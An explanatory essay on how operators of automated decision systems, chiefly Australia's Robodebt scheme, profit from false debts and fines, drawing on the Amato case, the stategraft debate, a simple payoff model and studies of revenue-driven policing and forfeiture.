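# Contestability when the operator of an automated system profits from its errors

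## What does it mean to profit from an automated system's errors?

Public agencies, insurers and their contractors use automated systems to find people who owe money, flag suspected fraud and refuse claims. Contestability is a person's practical ability to challenge such a decision as wrong and have it corrected. When the organisation running the system keeps the money from mistaken decisions, it has less reason to look for them. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which calculated welfare debts from averaged annual income, is a well-known example.

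### One debt, from data match to refund

Deanna Amato received Austudy, an Australian payment for students, between April and June 2012. The amount depended on her earnings each fortnight, which she reported at the time. Years later the Department of Human Services checked her reports against tax records, using a method described in Victoria Legal Aid's *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (2019), filed in her Federal Court case. The department divided her income from a café for the whole 2011–12 financial year by the number of days, multiplied by 14, and used the result in place of the fortnightly amounts she had reported. This calculation could easily make someone whose hours varied during the year appear to have under-reported their earnings.

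The department wrote to Amato in September 2017, at an address she had left about three years earlier. She no longer received benefits and had no duty to update it. A second letter came back marked "return to sender", but the department kept writing to the same address. In February 2018 a compliance officer phoned twice, left messages asking her to call back, and noted that since she had not answered, the tax data would apply. On 2 March the department demanded 3,215.38 Australian dollars, including a penalty of $291.10. In September it took her entire tax refund of $1,709.87, and Amato found out in January 2019.

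When she first complained, an officer noticed that the department had charged her for a fortnight in which it had paid her nothing, removed that fortnight, and confirmed the remaining $2,754.82. The department used its legal powers to get the real figures from her employer and bank only after she sued. These showed that it had overpaid her by $1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid her by $485.16 over the whole period. The department returned the refund in August 2019. In November, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019), the government conceded that the averaging, the penalty and the seizure were unlawful, and agreed to pay $92 in interest.

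So the Commonwealth, Australia's federal government, had the use of Amato's $1,709.87 for almost a year, at a price of $92 and her legal costs. If she had done nothing, it would have kept the money and still had a claim on the rest. She did not ask for the $485.16 in the case.

### Errors, appeals and reversals

The operator is the agency or company that uses an automated system to make decisions about people (AI law often calls it the deployer). In Amato's case, the operator was the department. A false positive is a finding of fraud, debt or ineligibility that the facts or the law do not support. Neither supported the finding against Amato.

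The error rate is the share of all findings that are wrong, whether or not anyone appealed. The appeal rate is the share of findings that the people affected challenge, and the overturn rate is the share of challenged findings that a reviewer reverses. The table uses invented numbers for a system that has made 1,000 findings.

| | Wrong findings | Correct findings | All findings |
|---|---|---|---|
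| Made | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Challenged | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Reversed | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| Left standing | 265 | 700 | 965 |

Here the error rate is 30 per cent, the appeal rate 5 per cent and the overturn rate 70 per cent. The error rate cannot be inferred from appeal statistics alone, because the people who appeal are not a random sample of the people accused. An operator that cited the 35 reversals in 1,000 findings, or 3.5 per cent, as the error rate would understate it, and a critic who cited the 70 per cent would overstate it. A system that made only 40 errors could have produced the same 50 appeals and 35 reversals, even though it would have wrongly accused 260 fewer people.

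### Four kinds of gain

An operator, or someone working for it, can gain from a finding by keeping a penalty, avoiding spending, earning a fee or meeting a target.

Penalties are the easiest form of profit to see. Victoria Legal Aid reports that Robodebt staff had instructions to add 10 per cent to a debt when the person had not supplied the requested information, and that this happened in about 72 per cent of cases in the scheme's first version. That money went to the government as a whole. American civil forfeiture, which lets police take property they connect with a crime without convicting the owner, brings the money much closer to the person making the decision. Carpenter (2023), in *Generating Revenue Through Civil Forfeiture*, reports that in thirty-two states and at the federal level, between 80 and 100 per cent of the proceeds go to funds that law enforcement controls.

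Avoided spending leaves less of a trace because the money never moves. The sociologist Spencer Headworth describes officials who improve public budgets by failing to pay people what the law gives them, for instance by improperly denying benefits (Wisconsin Law Review, 2024). In a small example from Amato's case, the officer rechecking her debt found the fortnight for which the department had not paid her. She was eligible for that payment, but the officer only took the fortnight out of the debt and did not credit her with the missing money.

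Private companies can also profit through fees. Probe Group, a debt collector working on Robodebt, told a Senate inquiry that the welfare department paid it a percentage of what it recovered, while the tax office paid it a flat rate. The New Daily's *Private debt collector paid by commission for Centrelink ‘robo-debt’ program* (2017) adds that the percentage applied to the money people paid back, not to the debt recorded. A payment that depends on the result in this way is called a contingency fee. Three collection firms earned $11,609,795 from the scheme between 2015 and 2021, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Government Debt Collection After Robodebt*, and the Royal Commission that later investigated Robodebt saw a conflict between the commissions and the firms' obligations to the people they were pursuing.

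Targets differ from the other forms of profit because nobody has to receive any money. A Parliament of Australia inquiry heard that the key performance indicator for an early version of Robodebt was the level of savings made. An official who meets such a target gains a good report or a secure budget. Private lawyers pursue large recoveries because their fees grow with the sum, and Lemos and Minzner (2014) ask why public enforcers do so too. Targets and fees can also be combined. ABC News' *Robodebt 'forgotten' as tough targets revealed for Centrelink debt collectors* describes tender documents under which three firms received equal shares of new collection work at the start, with work then shifting towards those that collected a greater percentage of debts.

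This can happen without anyone wanting a false accusation. The officers in Amato's case were following prescriptive instructions that barred them from relying on income a person had previously reported unless the department had already verified it, but allowed them to rely on the averaged tax data. An honest officer who followed these instructions would have produced the same false debt, so the problem does not lie mainly in people's motives.

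Treating every gain as suspect would also be a mistake. A tax office gains when its software helps it collect tax that people owe, which is presumably why it bought the software. In the table above, the money from the 700 correct findings is this kind of gain. The gain from errors is the money from the 265 people whose wrong findings stand, plus the use of any money taken from the other 35 until a reviewer sends it back. The test is whether the operator's or contractor's reward would change if the finding turned out to be false. Probe's commission depended only on repayment, so someone who paid a debt they did not owe, perhaps because finding six-year-old payslips was too much trouble, earned the firm the same commission as someone who did owe it.

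People often treat evidence of the first kind of gain as evidence of the second. Carpenter cites research in which a one-point rise in unemployment was associated with a rise of 8.5 percentage points in the value of forfeited assets, while higher forfeiture revenue was not associated with more solved crimes. This is decent, though correlational, evidence that police rely on forfeiture when budgets are tight, but it does not show how many of the additional seizures were wrongful.

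### Contestability, explanation and recourse

Contestability is a person's ability to get a decision changed because it is wrong. It differs from explanation, which tells the person why the operator made the decision, and from recourse, which tells them how to get a better result next time. An accurate explanation of Amato's debt would have been that her averaged income exceeded her reported income, but that would not have shown whether she owed the money. Recourse could not have helped her, since she had stopped claiming benefits years before. To contest the debt, she needed the fortnightly figures and someone who was obliged to look at them.

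Philosophers and computer scientists have only recently tried to define contestability precisely. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define it as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. They count a demand for review, correction or a rerun as a demand for revocation, and they require only that the evidence show a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review. They exclude the question of whether anyone should be using the model at all, which they call justification. Alfrink and colleagues (2023) had included much of that question in a broader definition built around human intervention. Huang and Grote separate contestability from justification because, they argue, a person contesting one decision needs different information from a public assessing a whole system.

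*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) looks for evidence that should make the decision maker reverse a decision by its own standards, and formally defines what it means for a decision to be wrong. To apply the definition to debts, let y be 1 if the person owes the money and 0 if not. The *normatively correct* decision is y. Since the operator cannot observe y directly, it picks a threshold τ that reflects how much risk of error it will accept. The *epistemically correct* decision is to find against the person when p(x) > τ, where p(x) is the true probability that someone with features x owes the money. The actual decision uses an estimate of p and the features on file, either of which may be wrong. A person can contest a decision on normative grounds if it differs from y, and on epistemic grounds if it differs from what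 the true probability and the true features would have given.

In their view, evidence can establish this by showing that equally well-supported models disagree about the person, that false data on file changes the result, or that the operator ignored facts that would overrule the prediction. Amato's case seems to fit the second category, because her file contained an average instead of her actual fortnightly earnings.

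Freiesleben and colleagues call contestability the counterpart of recourse, whereas Huang and Grote insist that the two are "not simply two sides of the same coin". The disagreement is partly about wording, since both papers agree that recourse accepts the decision and contestation denies it. But Huang and Grote are right that the two also differ in content. Useful advice for next time concerns things a person can change, such as work experience, while good grounds for a challenge often concern things they cannot change, such as race.

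The papers also differ on counterfactual explanations, statements of the form "you would have got the interview if X had been different". Huang and Grote think that such a statement can justify a demand for revocation if X is race, though they are pessimistic about using it to detect errors in data. Freiesleben and colleagues think that counterfactuals and other standard explanation tools show at most that the model errs somewhere among cases like the person's, which is not enough to overturn the person's own decision. The two claims are compatible because a challenge can be strong enough to justify a review but not a reversal.

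Neither bar is quite the right measure when the operator profits from errors. Amato did trigger a review in February 2019, but the department reviewed its own work and upheld most of the debt. Freiesleben and colleagues expect most disputes to end in negotiation, with decision makers giving way to good evidence if they remain committed to their own principles. That condition matters a great deal when giving way costs the operator money. Huang and Grote note that institutions may have an incentive to mask errors, and Freiesleben and colleagues note that decision makers have little incentive to hand over evidence against themselves. Yet both definitions stop at information or evidence, and for six months after Amato's first complaint, nobody was obliged to act on it. The definition of contestability should therefore include correcting the error.

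### Stategraft and its critics

*A Theory of Stategraft* (Atuahene, 2023) defines "stategraft" as state agents taking people's property for the public treasury in ways that break the state's own laws or violate basic human rights. Atuahene coined the word because standard definitions of corruption require private gain, and so exclude officials who break the law to raise public money.

Atuahene's main example is property tax in Detroit, which involved no AI. The Michigan Constitution forbids assessing a property at more than half its market value. In each year from 2009 to 2015, Detroit broke this limit for between 53 and 84 per cent of its homes. One family bought a house in 2012 for $20,000, and the city valued it at $46,000 for tax purposes. They could not pay the tax bill, and in 2015 the county foreclosed and sold the house for $500. Detroit's chief assessor told Atuahene that with so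 few resources and so little data "you will come up with garbage". On her account, his regret makes no difference. She compares stategraft to the tort of conversion, under which a person who takes another's property is liable even if they acted in good faith. Detroit allowed appeals for about two weeks each February, but this did not help the family, who did not know that an appeals process existed.

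Contractors count as state agents under this definition, and others can profit too as long as the state's coffers benefit substantially. A scheme like Robodebt would therefore not be excluded just because a collector earned a commission. Gipson Rankin's *The Midas Touch* applies the concept to the Michigan algorithm that falsely accused unemployment claimants of fraud. Scholars disagree about whether avoided spending counts. Headworth calls wrongful denials of benefits "preemptive stategraft", but Michelle Lyon Drumbl, in the same issue of the Wisconsin Law Review, concludes that denying a federal tax credit to people who may be eligible for it generally does not fit the definition.

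The main dispute is over the requirement of illegality. Atuahene requires a credible and well-supported claim that the state broke the law, but not a court ruling. She argues that lawbreaking by the state is a distinct moral offence because it breaches a standard the community has already settled on, whereas a charge of mere injustice can be met with "according to whom?" A declaration of illegality also carries the authority of whoever makes it and can make legal remedies available. She grants that lawful predation may do more damage.

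Carpenter replies that this leaves out too much, because police who take property under forfeiture statutes are mostly obeying the law. He would extend the term to laws that allow or encourage officials to exploit residents to fund a budget. Diller, Nagrecha and Bannon (2023), in *Reflections on Fees and Fines as Stategraft*, add a tactical worry that relying on illegality makes it harder to challenge practices that courts are inclined to uphold. Colgan, in *Illegality in a World of Predation*, shares the concern that lawful predation may be overlooked, but thinks campaigners can use the attention stategraft attracts to fight lawful predation as well.

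Atuahene has since tested her related claim that illegal taking for the treasury damages trust more than ordinary corruption does. In a survey experiment with Janice Nadler, respondents did not see such taking as a greater betrayal than corruption. This counts against the idea that the public regards stategraft as especially bad, but it does not affect the disagreement with Carpenter, because the experiment compared stategraft with corruption.

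On that argument, Atuahene's narrow definition has the advantage that one can prove a case meets it. It is also close to the idea of a false positive, since both require a finding or a taking that the law does not support. But it leaves out gains that the law allows the state to take from innocent people, as Carpenter's cases show. Michigan took a car that Tina Bennis owned jointly with her husband because he had used it, without her knowledge, to solicit a prostitute. The US Supreme Court accepted that she had not known but upheld the forfeiture, so an audit of the state's error rate would have counted the case as correct.

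## When does a wrong accusation pay?

A false positive pays when the money an operator keeps from it exceeds what appeals are likely to cost. Suppose a false finding brings the operator an amount G. The person appeals with probability a and, having appealed, wins with probability s. Every appeal costs the operator c to handle, and every appeal it loses costs it a refund of G plus a penalty L, which could be interest, damages or a fine. On average, one false positive is then worth this much to the operator:

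G − a·c − a·s·(G + L)

In an invented example, G is $1,000, a is 0.1, s is 0.8 and c is $100. One in ten wrongly accused people appeals and eight in ten of those win, so the operator refunds 8 per cent of its false findings. Per false finding, refunds cost it an average of $80 and handling appeals costs $10, leaving a gain of $910 if L is zero. L would have to reach $11,375, more than eleven times the sum in dispute, before the operator stopped profiting from false findings.

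A refund alone rarely removes the operator's gain because it goes only to people who appeal and win. At this appeal rate, a refund would be enough only if each appeal cost the operator $9,200 to handle. Even if every wrongly accused person appealed, the operator would still make $100 per error because one in five would lose. The table varies the appeal rate and holds the other numbers fixed.

| Wrongly accused people who appeal | Gain per error with a refund only | Penalty L that brings the gain to zero |
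|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100 | $125 |
| 50% | $550 | $1,375 |
| 10% | $910 | $11,375 |
| 5% | $955 | $23,875 |
| 1% | $991 | $123,875 |

The gain cannot exceed $1,000, but the penalty needed to make wrong accusations unprofitable has no upper limit, because penalties from the few successful appeals must offset the operator's gains from everyone who never appealed. In Deanna Amato's case, L was $92 in interest plus her legal costs.

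### Accusing more and checking less

An operator does not know which of its findings are false and has at best a probability p that a person owes the money. If a correct finding brings in G and a false positive brings in E, accusing someone is worth p·G + (1 − p)·E. With E at $910, accusing even people who almost certainly owe nothing is profitable as long as the expected gain exceeds the cost of sending the letter, so the operator's threshold τ for accusing someone falls almost to zero.

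Reducing E to zero would not raise the threshold much, because the operator would still gain from everyone who owed money and lose nothing on the rest. For the operator to wait until a debt was more likely than not, a false accusation would have to cost it as much as a correct one brings in. On these numbers, that takes a penalty of $23,875, about twice the penalty that stops errors from being profitable.

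The same gain gives the operator a reason not to check its findings. Suppose 300 out of 1,000 findings are wrong and a $50 check on each finding would identify all the errors before the letters went out. Checking them all would cost the operator $50,000, and it would also lose the $273,000 it would otherwise have made from the errors, so it would lose money even if the checks were free. A manager who sees only that checks are expensive and that recoveries fall wherever staff do them has enough reason to cut them.

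The operator also profits from making appeals harder. With no penalty, each percentage point off the appeal rate is worth $9 per false finding. With L at $11,375, it is worth $100, so a penalty meant to protect the accused also makes it eleven times as profitable to keep them from appealing. Short deadlines, confusing letters and appeal fees would all lower the appeal rate. *To Serve and Collect* (Makowsky, Stratmann and Tabarrok, 2019) describes an Illinois rule under which most owners who contested a seizure had to post a bond of $100 or 10 per cent of the property's value, whichever was greater, and lost that payment even if they won.

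### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the operator as a single body that bears all its own costs. In practice, one department may keep G while another pays for the tribunal, so c is close to zero for the people making accusations. Some of the accused never pay, so G is the amount collected, not the amount demanded.

Lawsuits can also come years later, when the officials who approved the scheme may have left. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a court will order refunds in ten years for everyone who has not already received one. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, this possibility reduces the $910 by only about $56. A large class action could still be ruinous, but officials who doubt it will happen have little reason to plan for it.

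Reputation and politics could discourage wrong accusations or encourage them. Stories about innocent people being accused can end a minister's career, but a crackdown on supposed cheats can win votes. Staff may refuse to send demands they believe are wrong, if their instructions allow it. Most ministers and staff also receive none of G themselves. Whether an organisation's revenue changes what its staff do is therefore an empirical question, and much of the evidence comes from police and traffic courts.

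### Ferguson

In Ferguson, Missouri, officials put pressure on the police in writing to raise more revenue from tickets. After a police officer killed Michael Brown there in 2014, the US Department of Justice interviewed half the city's officers and spent about 100 person-days on site. Its *Investigation of the Ferguson Police Department* (2015) concluded that revenue shaped the city's policing more than public safety did. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, quotes a March 2010 email in which the finance director warned the police chief that collections would be hard to raise "unless ticket writing ramps up significantly before the end of the year". The chief replied that he was considering shift patterns that would allow more traffic enforcement.

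*The New Due Process* (Reynolds and White, 2021) uses the department's findings to describe how far this went. Fines and court costs rose from almost 10 per cent of the city's budget in 2010 to almost 25 per cent by 2015. Supervisors posted monthly lists ranking officers by tickets written, and one appraisal criterion was an average of 28 tickets a month. Officers issued 90,000 citations and summonses in about four years in a town of 21,000 people.

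The municipal court was part of the police department, and its staff reported to the police chief. The council reappointed the judge every two years. When one member opposed his reappointment, arguing that fair handling of cases was worth some lost revenue, the mayor replied that the city could not afford any decrease in fines. A judge in this position is likely to lower the chance that an appeal succeeds, which is s in the formula.

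One woman parked illegally once, in 2007, and received two citations and a $151 fine plus fees. According to the Equal Justice Initiative's *U.S. Justice Department Finds Ferguson Police and Courts Targeted African Americans*, the court refused her partial payments and had her jailed for six days. By 2014 she had paid $550 and still owed $541. Her case was not a false positive, because she had parked illegally. Ferguson is strong evidence that a city can organise its police and court around revenue, but we cannot tell from these figures how many of the 90,000 citations were wrong.

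### Tickets and budgets

Ferguson came to national attention because of a killing, so it cannot show how common the practice is. Garrett and Wagner (2009), in *Red Ink in the Rearview Mirror*, followed North Carolina counties from 1990 to 2003 and found significantly more tickets in the year after revenue fell. They estimated that a 10 per cent drop in revenue growth went with a 6.4 per cent rise in the growth of tickets. When revenue recovered, ticketing did not fall. One plausible reason, given in *A Case Study of Municipal Taxation by Citation*, which covers three Georgia cities, is that once a city has built an efficient system for collecting fines, using it becomes routine, even if its leaders are not greedy.

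Hard times might also change how people drive, so a better test is whether tickets rise only where the city keeps the money. Mughan and Singla (2023), in *Police issue more traffic tickets when cities need revenue*, ran this test in Indiana. Cities there learn how much property tax they can collect only after finishing their budgets, and some have lost up to 48 per cent of the amount they planned for. A city with its own court keeps a large share of its ticket revenue, while revenue from other cities' tickets goes mostly to the county and state. Shortfalls led to more tickets only in cities that kept the revenue. The extra tickets went to white and wealthier drivers, who were more likely to pay. Judges also suspended licences for non-payment three days sooner for each one per cent increase in the shortfall.

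The economist Daniel Garrett (2023), in *Discussion of "Does Revenue-motivated Policing Alter Who Receives Traffic Citations?"*, praised the study but doubted that the shortfalls were so unexpected. He gave the example of Indianapolis, which he admitted was unfairly chosen. Shortfalls there stayed between 12.3 and 14.7 per cent of the levy from 2019 to 2023, and the state had forecast a larger loss for 2023 than the city suffered. This weakens the claim that sudden need caused the tickets more than it weakens the contrast between cities with and without courts, which is consistent with other research. Mughan (2020) found that cities with their own courts raise more from fines, and the Reason Foundation puts the difference at 62 to 98 per cent across 7,609 cities. Some of that gap may exist because cities that want fine revenue set up courts.

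Ticket counts can also be misleading, because drivers slow down when police watch the road more closely. Harvey (2020), in *Fiscal Incentives in Law Enforcement*, therefore also studied accidents. From 1999 the Canadian province of Saskatchewan kept all the fine revenue from towns with fewer than 500 people but only a quarter of it from larger towns. It directed the same police force in both. Harvey compared towns just above and below the cutoff. Police stops did not differ detectably, but accidents were about 76 per cent more frequent in the towns above it. Harvey infers that police worked harder where the province kept all the fine revenue, and that drivers there became more careful.

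A financial reward may have made roads safer, which is evidence against the view that revenue-driven enforcement only takes money from drivers. The estimate is based on 21 towns near the cutoff, each with a handful of accidents a year, and Harvey could not observe the patrols directly. Officers in the high-revenue towns also gave drivers about 14 fewer days to pay, which is hard to explain as a safety measure, and the share of fines paid late doubled from 3 to 6 per cent.

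### Forfeiture

The evidence on civil forfeiture is more mixed. Makowsky and colleagues used records of 31 million arrests in 36 states between 2002 and 2012 to test whether local budget deficits affected arrests differently where police could keep what they seized. They found a difference for drug arrests of Black and Hispanic people, but not for drug arrests of white people or for drug arrests overall. They describe this as an increase in arrests, but their coefficients for Black drug arrests suggest that deficits were associated with fewer arrests where police could not keep seizures and almost no change where they could. Keeping the money may have protected drug enforcement from cuts more than it expanded enforcement.

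Only about 11 per cent of their observations came from states where police could not keep most of the proceeds. Even there, police could sometimes get a share by working with federal agencies. *Civil asset forfeiture, equitable sharing, and policing for profit* (Holcomb, Kovandzic and Williams, 2011) found more of this sharing where state law was stricter. This makes a real effect harder to detect.

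Other researchers found little effect on policing. Kelly and Kole (2016), in *The Effects of Asset Forfeiture on Policing*, detected some statistical response to forfeiture revenue but called it "very weak" in economic terms. New Mexico abolished civil forfeiture in 2015, along with the financial incentive in criminal forfeiture. The Institute for Justice's *Research Finds Forfeiture Does Not Reduce Crime* reports no meaningful change in crime or arrest rates compared with other states. The institute campaigns against forfeiture and presents this as proof that the financial rewards achieve nothing useful. The result counts equally against the claim that rewards drive arrests, since removing them did not reduce arrests.

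Removing targets without removing the revenue has not done much. The Reason Foundation reports that researchers saw a slight increase in citations after four states banned ticket quotas.

Together, the studies make it likely that revenue influences enforcement when the organisation can keep the money, especially in discretionary decisions such as whom to ticket and how long to give them to pay. The size of the effect varies widely. None of the studies measured the share of accusations that were false, so the inference from more enforcement to more errors depends on the model.

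### The case for paying enforcers

Becker and Stigler's *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974) makes a serious case that letting enforcers profit would reduce bribery. An officer on a fixed salary can gain by accepting a bribe smaller than the fine and letting the offender go, which weakens deterrence. An enforcer who receives the fine has no reason to accept a smaller bribe and has more reason to catch offenders. Becker and Stigler suggested that competing private enforcers could do much of this work.

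A field experiment in Pakistan supports the claim about effort. In *Tax Farming Redux*, Khan, Khwaja and Olken (2015) randomly assigned 482 property tax units in Punjab to one of three performance-pay schemes or a control group. After two years, revenue was about 10 per cent higher in the units with performance pay, and about 14 per cent higher under the scheme that rewarded revenue alone, with little loss of taxpayer satisfaction. But bribery continued, and Khan and colleagues think the incentives gave collectors more bargaining power, so that taxpayers had to pay either larger bribes or much higher taxes.

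Other economists doubted that profit would direct enforcement well. Landes and Posner (1975) argued in *The Private Enforcement of Law* that private enforcement is clearly better in fewer areas than Becker and Stigler believed, partly because enforcers would over-enforce the laws that paid best. A. Mitchell Polinsky added in 1980 that strong deterrence reduces the enforcer's income, a point that *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* develops. An enforcer who earns money from each offence they detect therefore has a reason not to stop people offending.

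These objections concern real offences, but a reward large enough to make bribes unattractive can also make it attractive to accuse innocent people. False accusations also weaken deterrence, because obeying the law is worth less to someone who may have to pay anyway. The proposal guarded against them by letting enforcers collect only from convicted offenders and making them pay the defendant's legal expenses if they lost. This is close to the top row of the table, where every accusation gets a hearing and a $125 penalty is enough to make errors unprofitable. Even a modest legal bill would exceed $125. In Amato's case, however, the department took the money before any court had examined the debt.

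Automation also changes what work the reward encourages. A traffic officer has to patrol to find speeding drivers, so paying for results can produce useful work. When a computer compares two databases, each additional accusation takes almost no work, and most of the remaining labour is checking whether it is true. An operator that keeps $910 from each error has a reason to check less.

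## How did Robodebt raise false debts for four years?

Robodebt treated a person's average income over a year as proof of what they had earned each fortnight. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that this method was inaccurate and did not comply with the Social Security Act. Government lawyers had warned of the legal problem before the scheme began in 2015, and tribunal members were rejecting debts based on averaging by 2016. The scheme still lasted until November 2019, largely because officials under pressure to deliver savings kept the warnings and rulings from people who might have stopped it.

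### How averaging creates a debt

Suppose a student earns $2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of a tax year, then stops work to study. She claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports no earnings. Her employer tells the tax office that it paid her $26,000 that year. Averaging divides this by 26 and assigns $1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 when she earned nothing.

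The size of the debt depends on the benefit's income test. In this simplified example, the benefit is $400 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $400.

| Each fortnight | While working (13 fortnights) | While on benefit (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit paid | none claimed | $400 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | none claimed | $100 |
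| False debt | none | $300 |

Over 13 fortnights the false debt comes to $3,900, and a 10 per cent "recovery fee" raises it to $4,290, even though the student and her employer both reported correctly.

Suppose a dishonest student earned $1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, claimed the benefit for the last 13 and reported no earnings. He would have the same annual income and discrepancy as the honest student, but he really would owe $3,900. The annual figure is therefore a good reason to ask for payslips, but it cannot prove a debt. Honest students were especially exposed to false debts because the academic and tax years do not coincide, as a researcher who wrote a report for the Royal Commission pointed out in The Conversation.

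The department often averaged income over the employment period the employer had given, rather than over a full year. This would have cleared the honest student if the dates were right, but they were sometimes wrong, according to passages from the Commission's report in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

### From checking files to sending letters

The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, had been comparing welfare and tax records for years. In *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (2024), the judge Kyrou writes that before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed by hand the files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They often asked the person and the employer for more information. They seldom used averaging, and usually only when the recipient agreed and other information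 suggested it would be reliable.

Officers had reviewed about 20,000 files for each financial year. The new scheme was to cover 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, or about 14 times as many per year. The Commission thought the earlier reviews had probably found most of the overpayments from those years. If so, the typical new letter went to someone less likely to owe money, as the model in the previous section predicts when accusing people costs less.

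Robodebt also shifted the burden of proof to recipients. They received an income figure and had to disprove it, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier, though they'd had no reason to keep their payslips that long. The department still had legal powers to get the records from employers, but its officers stopped using them. If someone did not reply, or sent an explanation the department did not accept, the department averaged their income and demanded the difference. It then started taking repayments out of their current benefits unless they made a repayment arrangement within 28 days.

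To charge the 10 per cent penalty fee, the department needed evidence that the person had broken the law by failing to report a change in income. In practice, it treated the averaged debt as that evidence. The honest student in the example above would have paid $390 for failing to report income she never had. Kyrou concludes that the department was never justified in charging the fee.

### What Cabinet did not know

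The idea came from a compliance branch of Human Services that was under growing pressure to do more reviews. In June 2014 the branch cited a section of the Social Security Act that allows averaging in specific circumstances, and misread it as general permission. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* (2023), a guide to the Royal Commission's findings, notes that the two officials behind the proposal were not lawyers and that nothing shows they knew at the time that it was unlawful. The scheme may therefore have started as an honest mistake.

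Other officials noticed the mistake within months. In late 2014, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law and policy, obtained advice from its own lawyers, who warned that a debt based on averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Human Services also tested the method that year and found that just over 95 per cent of the averaged debts differed from the amounts its staff calculated by hand. This was clear evidence that averaging usually gave the wrong amount, but not that 95 per cent of those people owed nothing, since some of the differences may have been small and some averaged debts may have been too low.

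Social Services objected again in January 2015, and Human Services responded by removing the words "averaging" and "smoothing" from its draft brief. On 20 February, Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, signed a version that still included advice that the plan needed a change in the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee on 25 March did not mention averaging and contained a promise of "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". The committee approved it.

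According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), which summarises the Royal Commission's findings, the earlier brief linked averaging to the planned 866,857 reviews and to savings of about $1 billion. The most direct evidence that the incentive mattered is the Royal Commission's conclusion that the government could not have achieved the promised savings without averaging. Checking fortnightly earnings would have prevented most of the false debts, but it would have required many more staff and found fewer debts. Asking Parliament to change the law would have meant explaining averaging in public.

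The Royal Commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled by not asking why the need for legislation had disappeared. It rejected as untrue his evidence that officials had told him averaging was an established practice.

The department had another warning in May and June 2015, when it ran a pilot covering 2,600 people. About 60 per cent did not respond when it tried to contact them, far more than the budget had assumed. The Commission calculated from these results that about 60 per cent of the scheme's planned reviews would end in debts that were probably inaccurate because they relied on averaging. Staff drafted a brief on the pilot for the head of the department, but according to an email in November, it would not go to her. The Commission suggested that she may have preferred to hear the results in person or that staff may have been afraid to give her bad news.

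### Doubling down in 2017

By January 2017, a few months after the scheme moved online, journalists and welfare groups were reporting false debts almost daily. The department replied that about 80 per cent of its first letters between July and December 2016 had led to a debt. Critics called the other 20 per cent the scheme's error rate.

Neither figure measures the error rate. People in the 20 per cent had received a worrying letter, but the department had made no finding against them. The 80 per cent included debts that existed only because someone had not replied. Measuring the error rate would have required an independent check of those debts, similar to the 2014 test. From 2017–18 to 2019–20, the department used averaging to calculate between 52 and 66 per cent of debts each year.

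Human Services renamed the scheme in February 2017 and made staff take a manual step before the system could use averaging, but averaging continued. About four in five of the scheme's reviews came after the public outcry. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) counts 220,439 reviews in the online phase before 2017 and 928,751 in the two phases that followed.

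Complaining also became riskier. In December 2016 Alan Tudge, the Minister for Human Services, said on television, "We will find you, we will track you down", and added that people might go to prison. In early 2017 he gave journalists information about recipients who had criticised the scheme. The Royal Commission called this an abuse of power that distracted from and discouraged criticism. Recipients who challenged a debt now risked having the minister discuss their case in the newspapers.

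The Commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being pursued for debts under the scheme, and was confident there were other such deaths. By July 2017 Tudge knew of at least two deaths that families had linked to the scheme. Officials sometimes reviewed the person's file after a death, but did not review the use of averaging.

### Why losing at the tribunal changed nothing

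People who disputed a debt could ask the department to review it and then go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. The tribunal offered merits review, deciding each case afresh on both the facts and the law. Its first tier heard welfare cases in private, usually with only the applicant taking part, and did not publish its decisions. Either side could then ask for a second hearing at a higher tier, which usually published its decisions.

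On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a debt in law. He had sent the department legal questions in advance and invited it to the hearing, but it did not attend, and its written answer skipped two of the questions. Carney ordered the department to recalculate the debt from fortnightly salary records, which it had the power to obtain. The department's lawyers found no legal error in his decision, and the department did not appeal.

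Between 2016 and 2022, the tribunal's first tier made 431 decisions questioning the use of averaging and about 114 accepting it. Officials in 2017 had seen far fewer, since some of these came after the scheme had ended, but they were keeping track. An exhibit list published by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) includes an internal email about a third loss at the tribunal, with "now there's a fourth!" in its subject line. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the manager in charge of payment appeals received summaries of the cases but admitted she had never read Carney's ruling.

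The department argued in its defence that tribunal members disagreed, so it was free to prefer the decisions that suited it. The 114 decisions do show disagreement, but the Royal Commission found that, unlike Carney's, they had not considered the legal provisions that might make averaging unlawful, according to The Canberra Times. The department also helped prolong the disagreement by not telling tribunal members about earlier rulings against averaging, or that its own lawyers had seen no grounds for appealing them.

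A document from May 2018 gives a possible reason for avoiding an appeal. After another loss, a departmental lawyer advised against a challenge because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and could undermine the whole scheme. Social Services then discontinued an appeal in the case. Officials said they also avoided appeals to spare applicants a second hearing. The Commission was sceptical because the applicants' welfare did not seem to have been the lawyer's main concern.

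Not appealing also made financial sense. Even if the department had cancelled the entire debt after all 431 adverse decisions, it would have given up the money from about one in every thousand people with debts. A public loss at the second tier would have put the money from everyone else at risk. An operator in this position does best by accepting losses in individual cases that get no publicity. Carney gives a lower figure in an interview with the University of Sydney (2023), saying that only 5 in 10,000 people obtained access to justice.

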